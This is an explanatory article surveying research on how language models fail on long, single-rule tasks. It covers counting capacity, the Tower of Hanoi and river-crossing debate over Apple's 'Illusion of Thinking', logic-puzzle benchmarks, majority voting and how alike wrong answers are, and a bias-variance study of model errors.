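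Accuracy drops abruptly, as it also does on some planning puzzles. When Dai and Fan repeated the test five times on GPT-5, its accuracy was about 80% at 98 items and 20% by 107. Across all the measurements, the drop from above 80% to below 20% typically spanned about a tenth of the model's capacity.

Past that point, the wrong answers can look plausible. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, often gave a count exactly 100 too low, such as 197 for 297 items. Dai and Fan examined the internals of six open models and found that after the answers had gone wrong, the early layers still carried a weakened signal of the count, but the later layers no longer turned it into the right number.

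The capacity also depends on what the model has to count, much as Sato's horizons depend on the wording. Claude Sonnet 5 counted up to 89 letters when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs did. Across 16 models and 11 formats, differences between models accounted for most of the variation. Still, a user who relied on Claude Sonnet 5 to count to 89 would get wrong answers if the separator changed.

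### Slips inside the stable range

Models usually count correctly below their capacity, the length at which they abruptly break down, but they still make some errors. That length is therefore not the boundary of a zone of error-free performance. In the first version of the study, Dai and Fan described performance below it as perfect. The latest version tests every length, and in 284 of its 296 measurements the first wrong answer was an isolated slip, after which the model counted some longer row correctly.

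When Dai and Fan check their method by simulation, they set accuracy below the boundary at 96%. At that rate, a model would make an error at about one in every 25 lengths.

The published capacity marks where a model stops being right most of the time, not where errors begin. Using it as a limit for reliability would mean accepting errors on up to half of all tasks. Dai and Fan chose the one-half threshold deliberately. They explain that without it, the method might place the cut where accuracy drops from perfect to 95%, which they call a reliability boundary as opposed to a counting boundary. The reliability boundary is the relevant limit for unsupervised use, and it lies at or below the published capacity.

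Repeat tests suggest that users couldn't learn which lengths to avoid, at least near the boundary, whereas in the juggler problem they could in principle avoid fractions of 2/7. Dai and Fan retested ten models five times each from about 80% of their capacity upwards. For most models, the boundary was in nearly the same place each time, but the individual errors fell in different places. At any given length, the five answers agreed about as often as they would if each were an independent draw, even for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only one of the ten models that accepted a temperature of zero. The same problem affects strict horizons measured through a company's servers, since a second run at the same settings might produce a different limiter.

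### When does writing things down help?

Dai and Fan compared the counting capacity of 77 models with reasoning off and with reasoning on at medium effort. They included only models whose token counts confirmed that reasoning had been off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Capacity rose in some models and fell in others.

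| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 445 | 404 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August 2026) | 36 | 121 |

Two tests of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, so most of these differences mean little. DeepSeek's gain is too big for that variation to explain. Its figure of 121 comes from a repeat with four times the usual token allowance, because the model had run out of tokens the first time. Dai and Fan repeated the test this way for all 16 models whose reasoning had used up the allowance. With the new results included, the median change went from zero to one item, although ten of the 16 models still hadn't reached a clear limit.

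The result is surprising because reasoning helps so much with other long procedures. Dai and Fan gave three models tasks such as keeping a running total through a list of additions and subtractions, following a chain of words in which each points to the next, and stepping through a simple four-state machine. Claude Sonnet 5 could count only 89 letters but kept a running total through 320 changes without an error. GPT-5.6 Terra counted to 115 and was correct about 97% of the time on the four-state machine at up to 320 steps.

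Dai and Fan attribute the difference to whether the model can connect what it writes to a place in the input. In a running total, a model can write "after adding 14, the total is 52" and continue from the next line of the list, "subtract 9". When it counts identical letters, it can write "37 so far", but no letter in the row is recognisable as the 37th, so it would have to count from the beginning to find its place again. A person could keep their place by putting a finger on the page or crossing letters out, but the model has no way to do this.

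The models' visible reasoning fits this explanation. Dai and Fan read 697 chains of thought that ended in a wrong count. In the largest group, the model wrote out its own copy of the row, or a numbered list, and then reported where the copy stopped instead of where the original did. One model counted all the way to 1,000 before it remarked that this had been "a simulation of counting to 1000". In 434 of the 697 cases, the final answer couldn't be derived from the visible reasoning at all. (Dai and Fan caution that visible reasoning isn't a faithful record of what a model computes, and that some companies show only a summary.)

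A test in which models tracked four objects through a series of swaps supports the same account. Every swap is written in the prompt, so a model can go back and work through them one at a time. Of 13 models tested with reasoning on and off, 12 could follow more swaps with it on, and capacity rose by a median factor of 4.6.

These results also help explain Sato's puzzles. Parity can be treated as a machine with two states, even and odd, that switches whenever the next digit is a one. A model that handles four states for hundreds of steps should handle strings much longer than 11000 once it is allowed to write out its steps. Long multiplication can also be broken down into written steps. Writing is less likely to help with the eleven-bracket string, which consists of two runs of identical symbols, because the answer depends on whether each run has five or six. This may be why GPT-5.2-Thinking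 still got it wrong, though a model that can count over a hundred letters ought to manage six brackets. The cause may be the lack of commas, since several brackets in a row can end up in a single token.

Even where reasoning helps models handle longer tasks, they still make errors. At 320 steps of the four-state machine, only about 88% of Claude Sonnet 5's answers were right.

### Does counting matter for longer work?

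Dai and Fan study how language models count a row of identical letters, a task few people need done, because they suspect that long jobs depend on a similar ability. For example, a researcher who draws a conclusion from forty experiments has to keep all of them in view, including the failures, because no single line of the notes contains the conclusion. Dai and Fan call this task modeling and propose counting as its simplest case.

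They present this as a hypothesis and say they haven't shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks. Counting capacity does correlate with METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI agents can complete, even after adjusting for general ability. But that result covers only 24 models and came from a search through 66 benchmarks. The link between counting and object tracking comes mostly from differences between companies' models and is weak among models from the same company.

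If counting and longer tasks drew on one limited resource, doing both at once should make counting worse. Dai and Fan tested this on two models with several kinds of second task. After five repeats, only one task in each model reduced the count by more than a harmless text of similar length did, and in one model that difference could have been chance. Two effects that looked large in single tests disappeared when repeated.

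Dai and Fan themselves raise a more basic doubt about whether counting capacity limits agents at work. Agents write notes, and the tracking experiment shows how much notes can help, but counting capacity measures an ability that can't use them. A low capacity is therefore weak evidence that a model will fail at a long job, and a high one is no evidence that the model can do the job unsupervised.

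### What a calculator changes

The obvious remedy for errors on one-rule tasks is to let the model call a program. Sato notes that a model with a calculator could have an infinite horizon for multiplication. The calculator doesn't make errors on products of this size, so any remaining errors must come from how the model uses it. The model might skip the calculator when a product looks easy and get it wrong, or it might misuse the result in its next step. Sato raises both possibilities but doesn't measure how often they happen.

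A model can also send a tool the wrong input. Copying 127 and 82 into a calculator means reproducing only five digits, but a model that uses a program to count a row of 500 letters may first have to write all 500 into its request. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy rows of letters into a tool without counting them. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied rows of up to 420 letters accurately, and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448, about five times as many as it could count. On longer rows, Gemini left out blocks of between 50 and 200 letters, while Claude duplicated parts of the row. A counting program would then return the exact length of the wrong row, and nothing in its output would reveal the mistake.

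Dai and Fan point out that a different interface avoids the copying. If the letters are already stored in a file, the model can give the program the file's name, and the program reads the original.

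## Does accuracy decline gradually or collapse as puzzles get harder?

Testers can make a puzzle harder by adding disks, blocks or passengers without changing the rules, which lets them check whether tasks that need planning break down as abruptly as counting does. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, all at Apple, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to almost zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. Critics soon replied that faults in the experiments had produced the result, and other researchers have since repeated the experiments without some of those faults.

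### The four puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving the top ones.

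Shojaee and colleagues increased n one step at a time and collected 25 answers from each model at each size. A simulator checked every move. The models had no tools and could write up to 64,000 tokens. They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which share a base but differ in reasoning training. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller version of R1.

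On small puzzles, non-reasoning models matched or beat reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, reasoning helped. On large ones, both kinds of model scored zero. The reasoning models began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with seven or eight disks, but they mostly failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

The chains of thought got longer as the puzzles grew, until just before accuracy collapsed. Then they got shorter, although the models had plenty of tokens left. They shortened most in o3-mini and less in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

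The experiment by Shojaee and colleagues shows where models stop working, but it was far too small to find a zone of reliability. They call Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi "near-perfect", and they don't state that accuracy reached 100% even on the easy puzzles. Getting all 25 attempts right would rule out only error rates above about 11%, and all 25 attempts would be at the same problem, since there is only one standard five-disk puzzle.

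### Why a few extra disks matter so much

The rule for the Tower of Hanoi is the same at every size. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, and since one disk takes one move, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer.

Suppose a model uses this rule but has a one in 1,000 chance of getting each move wrong, independently of the others. The table shows how often it would write a perfect list. The token counts assume ten tokens per move, an estimate from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply to the Apple experiments.

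| Disks | Moves | Tokens in the answer | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 99.3% |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 96.9% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77.5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 35.9% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Effectively zero |

This imaginary model has the same chance of getting each move right, yet its accuracy on the whole puzzle falls from 77.5% to 1.7% between 8 and 12 disks. The same results form a smooth curve when plotted against the number of moves, so a collapse on a chart can come partly from the choice of horizontal axis. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies the same assumption to all four puzzles and predicts the slowest decline for Blocks World, where the number of moves grows only in proportion to the number of blocks.

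Real models only roughly fit a constant error rate. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, which corresponds to an error on about one move in 150. At that rate it would solve nine disks about 3% of the time, and its accuracy did collapse at nine. But if the error rate were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same move whatever the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. Length also can't explain a failure at move 4 of an 11-move river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training.

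### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen's first objection was that the models couldn't fit long solutions into their answers. He credits Claude Opus with most of the writing in his reply and has since corrected several errors. An early version assumed that a model had to write out the full list of moves again at each step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at seven or eight disks. Readers pointed out that the models don't do this. A single list of moves for 12 disks fits within the limit, so the limit can't explain a collapse at eight or nine.

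Lawsen then argued that the models stop early to keep their answers short, citing a model's output in someone else's replication that broke off with a remark about not making the answer too long. This may well explain some failures on the largest puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues replied that most mistakes come much too early to be explained this way. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. Shojaee and colleagues also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

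Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, avoided the need for long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is good evidence that the output limit isn't the whole explanation. Accumulated errors remain a possible cause, because the total number of moves was unchanged and one mistake anywhere still ruined the attempt.

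Two other set-ups did worse. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of the model take turns, the pair began to struggle at four disks. Most of their moves were legal, but they went back and forth without getting closer to the goal. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports the same problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1. Both models collapsed on the plain puzzle, and did so at a smaller size when they could make moves in a simulated environment, because they got stuck in loops. Random slips in copying out a known solution wouldn't produce loops, so the models in these runs had lost track of the plan.

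(Long solutions aren't out of reach in principle: a later system that split the work into single moves and took votes on each one completed more than a million moves without an error.)

### Impossible river crossings

The second objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving those puzzles. They have since removed the unsolvable puzzles, but they replied that the main result stands because most of the models' failures begin at three pairs, which is solvable.

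Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable river-crossing puzzles, running each one ten times. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with small puzzles that used a two-person boat, the kind that the models in the Apple experiments had failed to solve. The hardest puzzles were those with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

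With a four-seat boat, one routine works for any number of pairs. Two pairs cross, then one pair returns to collect the next. Every actor is always with their own agent, so nobody breaks the rule, and moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings. This routine doesn't work with three seats, so the solver has to search for one of a few solutions. A user who judged difficulty by the number of passengers would wrongly trust the model on five pairs with a three-seat boat and wrongly distrust it on 100 pairs with a four-seat boat.

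### One wrong move fails the whole answer

Shojaee and colleagues counted a list of 255 moves as a failure if even one move was wrong. Lawsen shows that such scoring can be harsh, since a model with 99.99% accuracy per token would get a 10,000-token answer entirely right only about 37% of the time. The score is weak evidence of whether a model understands the puzzle, but it is fair for someone who wants to carry out the moves without checking them, because one illegal move would make the list fail.

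Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the failures by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. It did slightly worse, failing at eight disks instead of nine. In Blocks World with four blocks, it failed at temperature zero but succeeded 44.1% of the time with sampling. They conclude that sampling isn't the main cause. The test is weaker than it looks because it used only one fixed puzzle for each size, and at temperature zero a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so its score is close to either 100% or zero.

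They also put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same point, which they took as a sign that the models can't reliably carry out logical steps. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that accuracy falls when the model is given the rule, but they attribute this to small errors that build up inside the model, not to a collapse of reasoning at any particular point. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 a rule that fixes every move of a ten-disk puzzle, labelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and asked for the first c moves. Accuracy stayed near 100% when c was small and then fell along a smooth curve, as it did in most of their other tasks, including reversing lists and multiplying numbers.

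Both explanations predict wrong answers on long puzzles, but they imply different remedies. Breaking the work into short, checked pieces should help a great deal if the model is making small errors, and much less if it has no workable plan. The wrong moves in the Apple experiments are compatible with either explanation, but the loops fit the second better.

### Letting the model write a program

Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, rather than list all 32,767 moves. He reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, in under 5,000 tokens, but says he couldn't afford enough trials for a proper statistical sample.

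Shojaee and colleagues answered that programs for these puzzles are standard exercises and probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They compared writing a program to using software in an exam on integration by hand. That is a fair defence of their experiment, but it doesn't help users decide what to do, because they can let the model write a program. Most jobs don't come with a textbook program, though, so the Tower of Hanoi can't show how much code helps on an unfamiliar problem.

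### Steep curves and gentle ones

Experiments on other puzzles found both gradual and sudden declines. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) reports that accuracy fell abruptly to zero when models had to find a path through a network of linked points. It collapsed earlier when there were more branches to search, and token limits weren't the cause. Even on a chain with no branches, accuracy dropped quickly at large depths, unless the prompt listed the links in the order of travel. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), every model solved water-jug puzzles perfectly at the first three difficulty levels, only Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at the fourth, and none did at the fifth.

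*PRIME* (2026), however, reports a gradual decline on a board puzzle, from 97.7% at board size 4 to 79.4% at size 12. These are averages over several models, which can hide sudden collapses in individual models, but the individual models' accuracy also declined gradually. The decline can also be very slight. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that on one of the simplest tasks that need a long chain of inferences, DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose as the chain grew longer but stayed below 1%.

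Raju and Netrapalli's curve can produce a flat stretch followed by a fall. In their model, errors push the internal state of the network away from the correct token, and the output is wrong if the push exceeds a threshold. For a task of length c, the accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, γ is its incomplete version, r is a noise rate, and q is the number of directions in which the state can drift. When q is 2, this simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). If r is 0.0001, the formula gives an accuracy of 22% at length 200, 63% at length 100 and 98% at length 50. At length 20, the predicted error rate is about one in 70 billion.

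If the formula held at small sizes, models would have an excellent zone of reliability in the tolerant sense. Raju and Netrapalli's data can't confirm that it does, because they usually took 200 samples at each size, and 200 correct answers rule out only error rates above about 1.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse at reversing short lists than the formula predicts. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro's additions, where the errors followed no smooth curve until the prompt forced the model to use one method for all lengths. A curve fitted to failures on long tasks is therefore poor evidence about rare failures on short ones.

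Reasoning models can make errors even on the easiest puzzles. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5 on 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels, with five puzzles of each kind per level. It solved 83.8% at the level labelled "trivial", then 69.5%, 58.1% and 5.7% at the three harder levels, which were meant for people. Accuracy fell most steeply at the hardest level, but GPT-5 had already failed 17 of the 105 trivial puzzles.

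### Do more cases mean more errors?

*HyperLogic* (2026), from Fudan University and Tencent, tests newer models on logic problems written in ordinary Chinese. Students wrote 228 short problems, which AI agents rewrote into a harder set called Base, made up of 195 stories with several questions each. The agents then rewrote some of the Base problems into 100 "Hard" problems with far more combinations to search. Two AI agents separately translated each finished problem into formal logic, a solver computed the answers, and a human expert settled the discrepancies.

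To see whether errors increase with the number of cases, the team split questions that ask for a list or a count at the median size of the correct answer. Large answers were lists of more than six cases or counts above 12. The last column of the table gives each model's error rate on large answers divided by its rate on small ones. All models ran at their highest reasoning settings.

| Model | Students' problems | Base, per question | Hard, no tools | Hard, with code | Error ratio, large to small |
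|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.8% | 92.6% | 13.7% | 40.3% | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.5% | 88.9% | 15.6% | 55.7% | 0.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 87.0% | 82.9% | 12.0% | 39.3% | 1.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.6% | 81.6% | 4.0% | 41.3% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.9% | 81.2% | 9.3% | 26.0% | About 1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 85.8% | 73.2% | 5.0% | 26.0% | 1.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.3% | 67.2% | 3.0% | 20.7% | 2.3 |

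GLM-5.3 erred more than twice as often on large answers, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was hardly affected. The two strongest models made fewer errors on large answers than on small ones. A user who restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to questions with small answers would have got about twice the error rate, so the number of cases is no guide to where that model is safe. These results don't show that more cases make a question easier, because the team didn't match the two halves for anything else, and a question with a short answer may have more conditions to apply.

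The first two columns are just as hard to reconcile with the idea of an easy zone. Per question, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were slightly more accurate on Base than on the students' short originals, where they missed more than one in ten. Some of those misses may be due to errors in the reference answers. The two leading models may also have an advantage on Base, because agents running them made the translations behind the answer key, and a misreading they shared could have survived the expert's review.

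Across all seven models, between half and two thirds of errors on Base were cases left out or wrongly included. Longer reasoning didn't reliably prevent these errors. On the hardest third of items, Claude Opus 5 typically wrote about 73,000 tokens when it was right and under 10,000 when it was wrong. The shorter outputs resemble the shortened chains of thought in the Apple experiments, but GLM-5.3 wrote slightly more when it was wrong.

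The Hard set tests Lawsen's argument about programs better than the Tower of Hanoi does. Without tools, no model got more than 16% right. When the models could write and run code, every one improved, by 17 to 40 percentage points. Adding a library for modelling logic problems raised the best score only to 57.0%. If a model mistranslates a rule, the solver gets the wrong problem, as with the miscopied rows in the counting tests.

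### The hard region moves

The puzzle size at which models fail varies from model to model, and it has risen quickly with new releases. Logic-grid puzzles, which ask who lives in which house and owns which pet, show this well. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible arrangements, so three houses with four attributes give 1,296. In early 2025, *ZebraLogic* reported that DeepSeek-R1 solved 98.4% of small puzzles, 95.7% of medium, 73.5% of large and 28.5% of extra-large ones. In 2026, *HyperLogic* tested three newer models on 200 puzzles from the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all of them, GLM-5.3 solved 99.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 98.5%. Progress is at an earlier stage on the harder puzzles in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026). Models released before late 2024 solved almost none of them, and the best model tested solved 27%. More reasoning effort multiplied GPT-5.2's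 correct answers by 81, but at the highest setting 35% of requests failed before returning any answer.

The largest change is on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When the set launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5% of 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) fixed errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems unanswerable, a model that could solve the rest would have scored 58%, so most of the rise must be real.

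That rise doesn't show whether models make errors on easy problems. None of the 43 problems is easy, and a model that gets one simple sum in 1,000 wrong could still solve nearly all 43. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 200 logic-grid puzzles, including sizes that most models couldn't solve a year earlier, but its answers didn't match the answer key on a tenth of the short problems that students had written.

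## Are the errors random or systematic?

GPT-5.6 Sol missed about a tenth of the students' logic problems, but that score doesn't show whether it would miss the same ones on a second attempt. Here, an error is random if the model usually gets the question right when it tries again, and systematic if it gives the same wrong answer nearly every time. Earlier results include both kinds. Near their limits, most models tested on counting made errors at different lengths in each run. Some of gpt-oss-20b's errors on school word problems remained after a majority vote.

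### What a majority vote can fix

Majority voting means asking a model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and only one wrong answer is possible. A majority of three is right when all three answers are right or exactly two are, which has probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

With p = 0.9, this is 0.729 + 0.243, or 97.2%. A model that always solves 90% of problems and always fails the other 10% has the same accuracy on a single attempt, but voting can't improve it.

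| Number of answers | Every answer 90% likely to be right | 10% of problems always wrong | One question with p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 90% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 90% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 90% | 24.7% |

The last column shows that voting lowers accuracy when the model is wrong more often than right. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a real example, a study by Bahuguna (2026) in which majority voting lowered a small model's accuracy on 56.6% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

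When a question has many possible wrong answers, the right answer wins a vote if it gets more votes than any other, even without a majority. Say a model is right in three of eight attempts. If the five wrong attempts give five different answers, the right answer wins by three votes to one. If all five give the same answer, it loses by five to three. The value of voting therefore depends on how often a model's wrong attempts give the same answer.

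Users can avoid a systematic error once someone has found it, as with the fraction 2/7. But asking the model again won't reveal it, and a unanimous vote may give false reassurance.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Reasoning models usually also differ from ordinary ones in training data and size, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, an open model family that can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). He tested the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes, along with two Olmo 3 reasoning models and two Gemma 3 models without reasoning training. Counting each Qwen3 mode as a separate model, eight models each answered 1,171 problems eight times at temperature 0.6, giving 74,944 answers.

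Althoubi measures how alike the wrong answers are with a collision index. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem, and nₐ of them are the particular wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The index is the chance that two wrong answers to a problem, picked at random, are the same. For the wrong answers 12, 12, 12, 14 and 20, it is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.3. It would be 1 if all five were the same and 0 if all were different. Althoubi averages the index over problems with at least two wrong answers.

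The table gives the index for the Qwen3 models and the share of "mostly wrong" problems, where fewer than half of the answers were right. Problems in MATH-500, AIME and AMC (another American school contest) have numerical answers, while those in GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple choice, with four and ten options respectively.

| Benchmark | Parameters (billions) | Collision index, reasoning on | Collision index, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off |
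|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8 | 0.509 | 0.379 | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32 | 0.487 | 0.297 | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| AIME | 8 | 0.263 | 0.141 | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| AIME | 32 | 0.193 | 0.096 | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| AMC | 8 | 0.253 | 0.218 | 6.0% | 30.5% |
| AMC | 32 | 0.594 | 0.163 | 4.8% | 31.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8 | 0.771 | 0.650 | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32 | 0.744 | 0.609 | 27.3% | 38.8% |
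| MMLU-Pro | 8 | 0.748 | 0.601 | 15.0% | 21.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32 | 0.771 | 0.590 | 11.4% | 18.6% |

Reasoning raised the collision index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. If reasoning made no difference, the chance of all ten rising would be one in 1,024. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparisons involve only two sets of weights, and four of the ten differences are too uncertain to rule out zero. Even with reasoning off, the errors were far from random. A model that picked blindly among the three wrong options on GPQA-Diamond would score about 0.33, and both Qwen3 models scored above 0.6.

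The models make fewer errors with reasoning on, so the averages for the two modes cover different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which each mode produced at least two wrong answers. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

Faulty answer keys could still explain part of the rise. If the key is wrong, a model that reasons well will keep giving the same correct answer and be marked wrong each time, which raises the collision index for that problem. Restricting the comparison to shared problems doesn't remove this effect, since both modes appear to fail when the key is wrong. The index also rose on AIME, where the official contest answers are less likely to be wrong, although neither AIME result is statistically clear by itself.

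### Why voting still helps

If reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, voting should help reasoning models less. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers improved the four reasoning models by only 1.1 percentage points on average, against 3.5 points for the other four. But the reasoning models had far fewer errors left to fix. Althoubi allows for this by dividing each gain by the largest gain possible:

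(accuracy with eight answers − accuracy with one) / (1 − accuracy with one).

Voting removed 25.0% of the reasoning models' errors on MATH-500 and 24.9% of the non-reasoning models' errors. On the other four benchmarks it removed less, 16.3% for reasoning models and 9.1% for non-reasoning models.

Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, which makes it harder for a right answer in the minority to win the vote. But it also cut the average share of problems where most answers were wrong from 0.369 to 0.136. When most answers were wrong but at least one was right, the vote came out right 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but there were too few of these problems to be sure of the difference.

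Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to answers that look more confident, for example because the model gave their tokens higher probabilities. Across all eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations significantly beat plain voting after a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers run many tests at once. Even without the correction, only five combinations passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

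Weighting votes by confidence gave the same answer as plain voting 98.5% of the time. When the two differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Confidence might still help a model decide when to decline a question.

Building larger models may not fix repeated errors either. Althoubi cites Tan and colleagues (2025), who looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 attempts. These errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones.

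### Splitting error into bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) investigated whether very capable AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They used a standard statistical method to split each model's error into bias, the part that repeats across attempts, and variance, the part that changes between them.

One version of the split works as follows. Write each answer to a multiple-choice question as a list, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Let y be the list for the correct answer, f the list for one attempt, and f̄ the average over many attempts. Then

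average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + average of ‖f − f̄‖²,

where ‖ ‖² means squaring the entries and adding them up. The left side is the error, and the terms on the right are the squared bias and the variance. Error-incoherence is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error.

Suppose the right answer is A. A model that always answers B has an error of 2, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers A nine times in ten and B otherwise has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.18, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. (The main results use a logarithmic version of the split, but Hägele and colleagues found similar patterns with this one.)

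They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, which Anthropic describes in its summary of the work as frontier models of summer 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. On the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance there comes from sensitivity to the prompt as well as from random sampling.

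Error-incoherence rose with the length of the chain of thought or, in the software tasks, with the number of actions. Questions that take longer are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions at every difficulty level. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

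The result for easy questions matters most for a zone of reliability. If the remaining errors on easy questions are systematic, voting will do little to remove them. But wrong answer keys can also make errors appear systematic. When the key is wrong and a model always gives the correct answer, the model appears to have pure bias. Such cases make up a larger share of apparent errors as models improve, so error-incoherence on easy questions would fall even if the models had no systematic errors. Hägele and colleagues assume for simplicity that the benchmarks' answer keys contain no errors.

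### Objections to the bias and variance study

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, accepts the link with length but disputes the emphasis on larger models becoming more incoherent. In the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. RobertM also objects to the word "incoherence", because a model with tiny errors would count as highly incoherent if nearly all of its error were variance, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as coherent. A reply on the researchers' behalf agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for AI alignment.

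The comparison of long and short attempts may not show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long argument may be able to make more of the options look plausible than a short one can, whichever model writes it. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question. Hägele and colleagues sorted these attempts by length afterwards. When they instead gave the models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So the evidence doesn't support cutting reasoning short to make a model more consistent.

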